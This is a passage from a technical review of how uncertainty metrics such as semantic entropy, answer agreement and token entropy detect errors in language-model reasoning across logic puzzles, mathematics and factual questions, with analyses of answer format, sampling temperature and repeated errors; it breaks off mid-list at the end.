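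The answer format could also explain the gap. MATH-500 is the only one of the four sets where the model doesn't choose its answer from a fixed list, and embedding similarity also averages only 0.54 on GPQA and 0.50 on the causal claims. Deleting the last lines of a mathematics solution may leave the result visible earlier in the text. Semantic entropy scored 0.50 when all the final answers were replaced with the correct one, but up to 0.80 on MATH-500 when the answer lines were deleted.

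For unedited responses, the paper gives exact figures only for TRACT and for combinations of TRACT with one other score. Adding exact-match repetition, a measure of how often the samples give the same answer, to TRACT raised the average AUROC on tracking from 0.64 to 0.80. The gains were smaller on MATH-500 (0.79 to 0.86) and GPQA (0.71 to 0.76). The tracking result is the most direct evidence that agreement among answers helps detect errors on one of the three puzzles.

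The evidence is still weak, because the paper gives no intervals or error counts for these results. Some of the results suggest that there were very few errors. For Nova Pro, a classifier that combined TRACT with embedding similarity had an AUROC of 0.20 on tracking puzzles it had not been fitted to. The pattern it learned from three quarters of the puzzles was therefore reversed in the rest, which can easily happen when there are few errors. With five errors in 250 puzzles, for example, a score unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC between 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of cases. Responses were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so some errors by the models that write long traces may be unfinished responses.

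### What the number of answers does on its own

A short calculation shows how much the answer format can matter. Suppose all puzzles are equally hard, the model samples five answers to each, and its wrong answers are random. The metric is the agreement share, and the label records whether the majority answer is right, with ties broken at random.

| Possible answers | Each sample right | Majority right | AUROC |
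|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 60% | 86% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 45% | 68% | 0.77 |

With two possible answers, wrong samples always agree with each other, as in the slip model. With seven, a wrong answer that wins the vote usually has only two of the five votes, and this low agreement makes the error easier to detect. The AUROC is 0.25 higher with seven answers than with two if the individual samples are equally accurate, and 0.15 higher if the majority answers are equally accurate. A comparison of truth-teller puzzles with seven-object tracking could therefore show a large gap in AUROC even if the metric responded to both kinds of reasoning in the same way.

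### Deduction and general knowledge in formal logic

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with more similar answer formats. In ProofWriter, a model decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In StrategyQA, it answers yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and a few unstated steps. The models answered each question five times in ordinary language and translated it five times into SMT-LIB, a formal language that a solver program can process. The paper tested how well the metrics predicted whether the solver's answer would be wrong.

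One of the metrics, grammar entropy, measures how varied the formal translations are in structure. A program breaks each translation down into the grammar rules that produce it and counts how often each rule occurs. The entropy is

H(G) = Σ_A π(A) · H(A), where H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here A is a type of expression, π(A) is how often that type occurs, and each p is the frequency of one way to build it. The table compares this metric with agreement among the direct answers and among the solver's answers. The error counts are inferred from the accuracies and other results in the paper.

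| Metric | o3-mini, StrategyQA | DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | o3-mini, ProofWriter | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.745 | 0.709 | 0.930 | 0.538 |
| Agreement, direct answers | 0.737 | 0.602 | 0.899 | 0.553 |
| Agreement, formal translations | 0.742 | 0.620 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Errors in about 100 answers | about 20 | about 33 | 1 | about 17 to 25 |

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the best metric depends on the task, with grammar entropy best suited to logic. Their main evidence is the AUROC of 0.930 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, which seems to rest on a single error. With one wrong answer and 93 right ones, the AUROC must be a multiple of 0.5/93, and 0.9301 is 86.5/93. All the other grammar-based scores in that column of the paper also fit this pattern, and both agreement scores fit one wrong answer and 99 right ones.

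A random score would rank a single error that high about 7% of the time, and the paper tests 25 metrics. All 100 AUROCs in its comparison are above 0.5, which would be surprising if the researchers had decided in advance whether a high or low value of each metric meant more uncertainty. If they chose the direction afterwards, a random score would rank the single error that well about 15% of the time. According to the abstract, checking the most doubtful answers removes 14% to 100% of errors, but 100% is easy to reach when there is only one error to find.

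Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made enough errors for a rough comparison. As a predictor of whether the solver's answer was right, agreement among the model's formal translations scored 0.736, about three standard deviations above chance, while agreement among its direct answers scored close to chance. The difference probably has more to do with using the solver's correctness as the label than with logic. The model's direct answers on ProofWriter were right only 41% of the time, compared with 75% for the solver's answers, so consistent direct answers are weak evidence that the solver is right.

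DeepSeek-V3 made many errors on both StrategyQA and ProofWriter, so its token probabilities allow a fairer comparison of the two datasets. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 on StrategyQA and 0.52 on ProofWriter, while perplexity had 0.62 and 0.59. By these metrics, the model's errors were no easier to detect on the deduction task (ProofWriter) than on the general-knowledge task (StrategyQA).

### Biology and mathematics

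*When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) compared school and university subjects using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Most questions have ten options, so the number of options is unlikely to explain differences between subjects. The metric was the token entropy of the answer, which was only one or two tokens long. A larger model judged whether each question required complex reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for four models.

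| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Philosophy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Engineering | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| No complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The abstract highlights Phi-4's results of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. This gap is too large to be noise, given 717 biology and 1,351 mathematics questions. All four models do better in biology than in mathematics. But the choice of model matters as much as the subject, since Qwen 72B scores 0.73 in mathematics, the same as Phi-4 in biology.

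Sychev and colleagues attribute the differences between subjects mainly to the amount of reasoning required, but their results support this only weakly. For Phi-4, AUROC differs by 0.18 between biology and mathematics, compared with 0.03 between questions with and without complex reasoning and 0.06 between questions that need few steps and those that need many. Philosophy has the smallest share of questions that require complex reasoning, about half, yet it doesn't have the highest AUROC for any of the models. Either the judge's labels are unreliable or something else about the subjects matters more.

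Lucky guesses can't account for the low figures, because with ten options the ceiling from Althoubi's formula is still 0.87 for a model that gets only 30% of the questions right. A more likely cause is that the models answered without writing out any steps. A model that hasn't done the calculation may assign a high probability to one option, perhaps because it looks like a typical answer. If so, the result for mathematics may not apply to logic puzzles that a model solves in a long trace.

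### The same kind of task with different results

An uncertainty metric's performance can differ as much between two sets of arithmetic word problems as between biology and mathematics. SVAMP problems usually take one or two steps, and GSM8K problems take more. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, for one model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 on SVAMP and 0.54 on GSM8K, while length-adjusted token entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.54. Both sets are arithmetic and ask for a number, so neither the subject nor the answer format explains the drop, and difficulty is the most likely cause.

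However, AUROC isn't always lower on the more difficult dataset. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), the perplexity of Qwen3-8B detected errors better on GSM8K (0.67) than on the easier SVAMP (0.59). The model may make few errors on SVAMP, and some of those may come from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, which uncertainty metrics can't be expected to detect. So the effect of difficulty may depend on how often the model answers correctly.

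Ding tested tasks close to the lower end of that range. On 50 AIME competition problems, which GPT-4.1-mini nearly always got wrong, agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "true" were all weak predictors of correctness. Stated confidence was hardly usable because the program could extract it for only three of the problems. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, versus 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence had the lower, and therefore better, area under the risk-coverage curve (0.30, versus 0.44 for agreement). With so few questions, all of these differences could be noise.

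Some metrics also rank differently from one task to another. The table shows AUROCs from *Embedding Semantic Entropy* for a single model on SVAMP and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

| Metric | Arithmetic (SVAMP) | Biomedical (BioASQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Ungrouped entropy probably does worse on the biomedical questions because there are many ways to phrase a biomedical answer but few ways to write a number. The result for the probability of "true" may depend more on the kind of task than on the answer format. The model can judge a biomedical fact from memory, but checking a sum requires calculation, and the model normally has no room to calculate when this metric is used. Logic puzzles also take several steps to solve, so asking the model for an immediate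 verdict may work poorly there too.

### BIG-Bench Hard within a larger benchmark

The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues is much larger than these studies and includes all three puzzles, but combines them with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers trained most of the methods on 10,000 questions from ten other datasets, so the results measure how well the methods carry over to new tasks. The table gives averages over the six models and six test sets.

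| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on the whole trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text classifier that also uses the division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Hidden states of the steps, linked in a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Hidden states of the steps, in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Hidden state of a single step | 0.598 | 0.197 |

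The AUROCs vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06, so the order of the top five methods is uncertain. The text classifier looks less useful in practice than its first place suggests, because it recognized only 29% of the wrong answers at the threshold used for the benchmark's accuracy figures.

The main results treat BIG-Bench Hard as a single set of 6,509 questions. The three puzzles make up 1,750 of these, or about 27%, according to the counts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The number of answer options ranges from two for truth-tellers to 18 for a task about coloured objects. A classifier that uses the trace can easily identify the task, so part of its AUROC on the pooled set may come from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

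The same effect may explain a difference in calibration. Most methods' probabilities matched actual accuracy better on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro than on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro each combine many tasks or subjects, so a method can become better calibrated just by recognizing which ones a model finds difficult.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues have published all their traces with correctness labels, so anyone could calculate separate AUROCs for the three puzzles without running the models again. This would cover only metrics that work from a single response. Anyone doing this would also need to check for traces cut off by the 4,096-token limit and account for the roughly 6.5% of responses that the researchers excluded, mainly because they were empty or repetitive.

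### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can isolate the effect of the answer format by scoring the same responses in two ways. For a truth-teller puzzle about three people, which has eight possible answers, the researcher can compute the agreement share and its AUROC first for the last person alone and then for all three together. The model, clues and traces are identical, so the kind of reasoning can't explain any difference. The error rate also changes, because all three statuses have to be right in the second scoring, but a calculation like the one above can estimate how much of the difference comes from that.

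Researchers can match difficulty between tasks by adjusting the length of the puzzles. If a model's majority answer is right on 70% of tracking puzzles with a given number of swaps, they can look for the number of truth-teller statements that gives the same 70%. The spread of difficulty should also be similar, because errors are easier to detect in a mixture of very easy and very hard puzzles than in a uniform set with the same average. The truth-teller task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* mixes 40 puzzles in the easier LiveBench format with 160 harder ones that contain circular statements, so the two groups need separate AUROCs.

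When a score varies between samples, comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does this for a score based on how often a model reaches the same answer again when it restarts from part of its trace. The average AUROC within problems still ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain that range, but the model, the answer format or the kind of reasoning could.

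## Sampling temperature

Studies of these metrics also differ in the temperature they use. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* uses 0.3 for its tracking results, while Althoubi used 0.6, Arana and colleagues 0.7, and Ding 1. If a metric's performance depends on temperature, part of the difference between two studies' results may come from temperature rather than the task.

The obvious test is a temperature sweep, which repeats the same experiment at several temperatures. No published study appears to have run one for uncertainty metrics on logical deduction, object tracking or truth-teller puzzles, so what we know comes from calculation and from sweeps on other tasks.

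### From one step to the final answer

Temperature affects the choice of each token, and some of those choices decide a step of the reasoning. Suppose the model is about to write either "lies" or "tells the truth", and at a temperature of 1 it picks the right option with probability 0.8. The right option is then four times as likely as the wrong one. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 16 and the probability of a correct step rises to 0.94, while at a temperature of 2, the ratio becomes 2 and the probability falls to 0.67.

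The table applies the slip model to puzzles with four such steps. The tracking puzzle has seven people, and a mistake leads to a randomly chosen wrong person.

| Temperature | Step right | Truth-teller answer right | Tracking answer right | Each wrong tracking answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
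| 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The model's raw scores are the same in every row, but the samples vary greatly with temperature. Five truth-teller samples all agree 93% of the time at temperature 0.25, 33% at 0.5 and 7% at 1. At 0.25, someone comparing five samples would usually see no sign that the model was unsure of every step. At 2, the truth-teller answers are close to an even split, so they barely show which one the model scores higher. The tracking answers are still informative at 2 because the right person is about twice as likely as any other.

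High temperatures also produce tokens that the model would otherwise almost never write. Suppose 100,000 such tokens share 0.01% of the probability equally at a temperature of 1. Their combined share grows to 0.3% at 1.2, 8% at 1.5 and 70% at 2. In a trace of 200 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is 2% at a temperature of 1 and 44% at 1.2. Some would be harmless, but others would garble a name or a clue and cause a mistake that has little to do with the difficulty of the puzzle. Many programs can exclude the least likely tokens before drawing, so two studies that both report a temperature of 1.2 may have quite different samples.

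### Accuracy and detection

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) suggests generating the final answer at a low temperature and the extra samples used to measure uncertainty at a higher one.

A calculation shows why this can help. Suppose a model solves truth-teller puzzles with four links. Four in five puzzles are clear, and the model reads each of their links correctly 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. The rest are tricky, with one link that the model misreads 90% of the time. The user sees the greedy answer, which is right on every clear puzzle and wrong on every tricky one. The table gives the accuracy of a single sample at each temperature and how well the answer entropy of five extra samples detects wrong greedy answers.

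| Temperature of the samples | Accuracy of one sample | AUROC of answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 79% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.58 |

At a temperature of 0.5, five samples agree on almost all the clear puzzles and on 94% of the tricky ones, so entropy rarely distinguishes the two kinds. At 2, the samples often disagree on both. Detection works best in between, at temperatures where single samples are already less accurate. Using 0.5 both to generate the answer and to sample for entropy would give good answers but an almost useless metric. Using 1.5 for both would improve the metric but lower accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

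The best temperature depends on how much more likely the model is to misread the tricky link than to read it correctly. If it misreads that link only 60% of the time and reads the other links correctly 95% of the time, the AUROC is 0.91 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at temperature 1. A higher temperature does not correct the tricky puzzles in either case, because the misreading remains more likely at every temperature. Raising the temperature also makes agreement harder to measure, because the samples are more random. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* points out this problem for mathematics. On the clear puzzles, the variance of the measured agreement is about five times as large at temperature 2 as at temperature 1.

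Keeping the judged answers fixed also makes a temperature sweep easier to interpret. If researchers draw new answers at each temperature, the set of errors and the metric both change, and either could affect the AUROC.

### Factual questions and function calls

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest temperature sweeps in *Inv-Entropy*. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA with only a name. The table gives AUROC at four temperatures.

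| Metric | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LUQ (average entailment) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Graph degree | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

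Semantic entropy, lexical similarity and LUQ all improve as the temperature rises, as we would expect if the samples at 0.3 were too similar to show much uncertainty. Standard deviations are around 0.05, so the uneven results for graph degree may be noise. On a second dataset, of science questions, graph degree rose steadily from 0.57 to 0.82, and semantic entropy rose from 0.55 to 0.77.

Stated confidence isn't calculated by comparing samples, so more varied samples can't explain its decline. The answers may have changed, the stated percentages may have become more random, or the decline may be partly noise. On the science questions, stated confidence showed no clear trend.

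The figures for kernel language entropy are probably reversed. An AUROC of 0.16 means that wrong answers usually got lower scores than right ones, and flipping the sign would give 0.84, the highest in the table. Another result in the paper supports this. An uncertainty metric should usually rise as answers become more varied, but on TriviaQA the score was higher at temperature 1.4 than at 0.3 for only about 1% of questions.

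Differences in temperature may also affect the paper's main comparison of methods. The TriviaQA score for semantic entropy in that comparison, 0.58, was measured at a temperature of 0.3. The paper's own metric, which compares answers to reworded versions of a question, scores 0.79, but judging by the results for its variants, this score seems to come from a temperature of 0.7. Semantic entropy scores 0.68 at that temperature, which would cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.11.

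Song and colleagues also propose judging a metric by how often its score rises with temperature, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. This usefully checks whether a metric responds to randomness, but not whether it detects errors. A score that rose by the same amount for right and wrong answers would pass the check without separating them any better.

Other sweeps found smaller or less regular effects:

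- *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on TriviaQA. Without extra training, the AUROC of four sampling metrics changed by about 0.03 at most between 0.6 and 1.0.
- *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested models that choose which program function to run. Compared with a temperature of 1, the AUROC of a version of semantic entropy fell by up to 0.09 at 0.5 and rose by up to 0.04 at 1.5. Going above 1.5 undid the gains.
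- The multimodal study mentioned above varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images. Most of the existing methods did best near 1.
- *From Tokens to Semantics* tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally made it less common for all samples to have the same meaning, but they didn't consistently raise the AUROC, and the best setting depended on the dataset.

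Error detection suffers most clearly at low temperatures. The exact temperature seems to matter much less between about 0.7 and 1, and above 1 the results depend on the task and the metric.

### Falling entropy in arithmetic

Zhao's test flags solutions whose answer entropy rises between steps. Zhao sampled the solution being judged at a temperature of 0.1 and used a different temperature only for the short completions after each step. The table gives results on 300 GSM8K problems, with the AUROC calculated as before.

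| Temperature of the completions | Solutions flagged | Accuracy gap (points) | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 23.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 16.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 26% | 21.9 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 28% | 14.4 | 0.56 |

Zhao argues that low temperatures underestimate uncertainty and high ones add noise. The smaller gap at 1.0 fits the claim about high temperatures, but the largest gap is at 0.3, where uncertainty should have been underestimated most. These differences are probably due to chance, since the 95% interval for the gap at 0.7 runs from 9.5 to 34.3 points and includes all four values. The solutions also seem to have differed between runs, since the number of right answers varied from 189 to 194. The results suggest that the flag carries some information at every temperature tested, but they don't show which temperature is best.

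### Mixing temperatures

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) propose sampling at several temperatures instead of searching for the best one. The method draws a different temperature for each sample, then computes the uncertainty metric from all the samples. Their experiments used five samples per question, one each at 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, so the set of temperatures was fixed rather than random. They judged a separate answer sampled at 0.1.

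The experiments covered four open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and four question sets on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at a temperature of 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on arithmetic, while for Falcon-7B it worked best at 1.0 on the same trivia questions. A temperature tuned for one model and question set may therefore be a poor choice for another.

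Cecere and colleagues compared mixed temperatures with three ways of choosing a fixed one. The most demanding comparison was with the temperature that gave the highest AUROC on the test questions, which a user couldn't know in advance. The second was with the temperature that did best on average for other models and datasets, and the third was with a random choice. The table gives the average shortfall in AUROC, as a percentage of the AUROC at the best temperature. The split between metrics is calculated from the paper's detailed results.

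| Metrics | Mixed temperatures | Best on other data | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Four based on entropy or number of meanings | 2.6% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Probability of "true" | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Mixing temperatures helps the metrics that measure variation among samples, but it did worse than a random fixed temperature for the probability of "true". To compute that metric, the model is shown its sampled answers and asked to judge one, so the metric doesn't measure their variation directly.

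The improvements are modest. An AUROC of 0.75 at the best temperature would drop to about 0.72 with mixed temperatures and 0.71 with the setting chosen on other data. The paper reports "statistical parity" between mixed temperatures and the best fixed temperature, but this only means that the difference was not statistically significant. For Mistral-7B on trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 with mixed temperatures and 0.82 at the best fixed temperature.

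Arithmetic is the closest of the four tasks to a logic puzzle, and mixing did particularly well on it. The table shows the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy.

| Model | Best temperature | Mixed temperatures | Best on other data | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
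| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

For Falcon-40B, the temperature that worked best on other data did worse than a randomly chosen one. Anyone who can't tune the temperature on labeled logic puzzles would face the same risk, so mixing temperatures is a reasonable default for entropy-based metrics. But the study tested no temperature above 1.0, and the models were asked for roughly one-sentence answers, so it is unclear how well mixing works on long reasoning traces.

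### Token entropy on easy and hard problems

Temperature affects token entropy in two ways. First, it changes the probabilities computed from the model's raw scores. For the choice among Plover, Heron and Kestrel, the same raw scores give an entropy of 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2. Second, a higher temperature makes the model write less likely tokens more often, which can raise the entropy of the tokens that follow.

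*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, programming, and social and logical reasoning. For each problem, the models generated 1,024 traces at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy trace. The paper always calculated entropy from the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, so the sampling temperature did not directly change the probabilities used in the calculation. Average token entropy still rose with sampling temperature in the AIME competition problems examined.

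On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model could solve fairly often, entropy rose faster with temperature in wrong traces than in right ones. At high temperatures, right traces therefore had lower entropy than wrong ones, as an uncertainty metric requires. At low temperatures, right traces had higher entropy, so a rule that flags high entropy would flag them more often than wrong ones. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain these results, because the comparisons are between traces for the same problem.

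Wu and colleagues found a clear entropy gap between right and wrong traces across the full set of AIME problems at higher temperatures, but the gap was not reliable on hard problems. In their example of a hard problem, only two of the 1,024 traces were right, and they did not consistently have lower entropy than the wrong ones. Two traces are too few to establish a general rule, but the example suggests that averages over a whole dataset can mislead, because most of the right traces come from easier problems.

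Average accuracy can hide a similar difference. The average share of correct traces was nearly the same at all temperatures, but the models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. On one AIME problem, two of 1,024 traces were correct at 0.7 and none at 0.9. This difference alone could easily be luck, since a success rate of two in 1,024 would produce no successes in 1,024 traces about 14% of the time. Stronger evidence is that drawing 13,312 traces at a single temperature solved no more problems than drawing 1,024, while spreading the samples over different temperatures solved about two more of the 30.

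Agreement across temperatures doesn't guarantee a right answer. To save computation, Wu and colleagues stopped sampling a problem once the same answer had at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. This made almost no difference on mathematics and programming. But on Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what characters in a story believe, the share of questions for which Qwen3-1.7B produced at least one right answer fell from 55% to 42%. On many of the questions it no longer got right, most samples at every temperature probably gave the same wrong answer. The faster method also left out the lowest temperatures, which may explain some of the loss.

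### Whether a sweep is worth the cost

A temperature sweep arguably adds little to a benchmark. Changes between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 were small in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, *From Tokens to Semantics* found no consistent gain from higher temperatures, and each extra temperature requires a new set of samples. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) kept the temperature fixed for all 685,000 responses in its scientific question-answering benchmark, where four temperatures would have required about 2.7 million. The paper lists the fixed setting as a limitation and leaves its effects to future work.

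The argument is reasonable for a benchmark that uses a moderate temperature, but it doesn't hold at low temperatures. In the TriviaQA results, stated confidence scores 0.12 higher than semantic entropy at temperature 0.3 and 0.15 lower at 1.4. Someone who tested only at 0.3 would therefore choose a different metric from someone who tested only at 1.4.

A higher temperature might also have improved the near-chance tracking results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. But temperature can't fully explain those results, because the same scores did better on competition mathematics at the same temperature.

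The closest thing to a temperature sweep on puzzles is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), which examines whether models do better or worse when they change approach mid-trace. It covers crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. In mathematics, changes of approach were associated with lower accuracy at every temperature, although the difference shrank as the temperature rose. On crosswords, they were sometimes associated with successful corrections at low temperatures, but this benefit weakened and could reverse by 0.7. The models solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, so those results are not very informative. A change of approach could therefore indicate an error in one task and a successful correction in another, but the study did not test the uncertainty metrics discussed here.

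A temperature sweep on the three logic puzzles would take fairly little compute. Ten samples at each of four temperatures for the 1,750 original questions would come to 70,000 responses, about a tenth as many as Müller and colleagues collected. Using a model that still makes enough mistakes, researchers could draw one answer per question at a low temperature, grade it once, and use the same grades to test the samples from all four temperatures.

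## Errors repeated in every sample, and signals that can expose them

Sampling at several temperatures can reveal uncertainty that sampling at a single low temperature would miss. It doesn't help with repeated errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The limit on agreement metrics

Suppose a fraction c of the wrong answers and a fraction u of the right answers are unanimous. Every agreement metric gives all unanimous answers the same score, the lowest it has. To find the highest possible AUROC, we can pair each wrong answer with each right one and add up the points:

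- If the wrong answer isn't unanimous, the best a metric can do is rank it above every right answer. These pairs contribute at most 1 − c.
- If both answers are unanimous, they tie. These pairs contribute cu/2.
- If only the wrong answer is unanimous, the metric ranks it as safer than the right one, and the pair contributes nothing.

The sum is

AUROC ≤ 1 − c + cu/2 = 1 − c(1 − u/2)

With c = 0.4 and u = 0.9, the limit is 0.78. These values of c and u are close to the proportions in the experiment by Arana and colleagues, where 40 of the 101 wrong answers and 381 of the 419 right ones were unanimous.

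A better measure of disagreement would improve error detection very little here. Flagging every puzzle with any disagreement gives an AUROC of ½ + (u − c)/2, or 0.75. Agreement share, margin and entropy differ only in how they rank the answers that aren't unanimous, and a perfect ranking of those answers would add only (1 − c)(1 − u)/2, or 0.03.

The limit also depends on the number of samples, because a larger set is less likely to be unanimous. The table shows how often all samples agree on a wrong answer, for different probabilities of that answer in a single sample.

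| Chance of the wrong answer per sample | 5 samples | 15 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% |

Going from 5 to 50 samples would expose most errors in the first row and almost none of those in the second. Some right answers would also no longer be unanimous, so AUROC may rise less than the fall in c suggests.

### How common repeated errors are

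In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as repeated if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

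This could make agreement a worse detector as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 10 repeated errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 5 varying and 10 repeated. If u is 0.9 for both, the limit on AUROC is 0.86 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well different methods separate each kind of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

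| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy does best on varying errors and worst on repeated ones. The formula predicts the poor result on repeated errors, because when every wrong answer is unanimous, c is 1 and the AUROC is u/2, which can't exceed 0.5. An average AUROC of 0.46 would mean that about 93% of the right answers were unanimous. Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the entropy came from a separate set of samples.

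Common misconceptions are another likely source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular false belief. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models compared. TruthfulQA is not a logic task, and a model that has learned a myth may behave differently from one that misreads a clue.

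The setup may also explain part of semantic entropy's low score. TruthfulQA supplies right and wrong answers to each question, and the study's classifiers judged these answers. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same value, so if the comparison used the same question-answer pairs, it could hardly have scored much above 0.5.

### Signals from inside the model

A model's raw token scores may carry information that agreement between samples does not. Adding 5 to every token's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so entropy does not depend on the overall level of the scores. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that this level tends to be higher on material the model knows well. They measure uncertainty as the negative of the average raw score of the tokens the model wrote.

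They tested the new score on factual questions where all samples had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such questions, while the new score reached 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets, which is better but still weak. Ordinary next-token training doesn't directly reward any particular overall level of the score, so the same score may mean different things in different models.

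Classifiers trained on hidden states do better, but they need labeled examples and don't always carry over to new questions. In the study by Cho and colleagues, such classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA for the same four models. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. This suggests that a classifier trained on one type of logic puzzle may fail on another.

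### Having a model rank its own solutions

Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, propose a method for cases where the answers agree but the reasoning may be flawed. The model compares its own solutions, and the metric measures how stable the resulting ranking is:

1. The model writes five solutions at a temperature of 0.7, each with a different prompt.
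2. A program randomly picks four pairs that together link all five solutions, and the model chooses the better solution in each pair.
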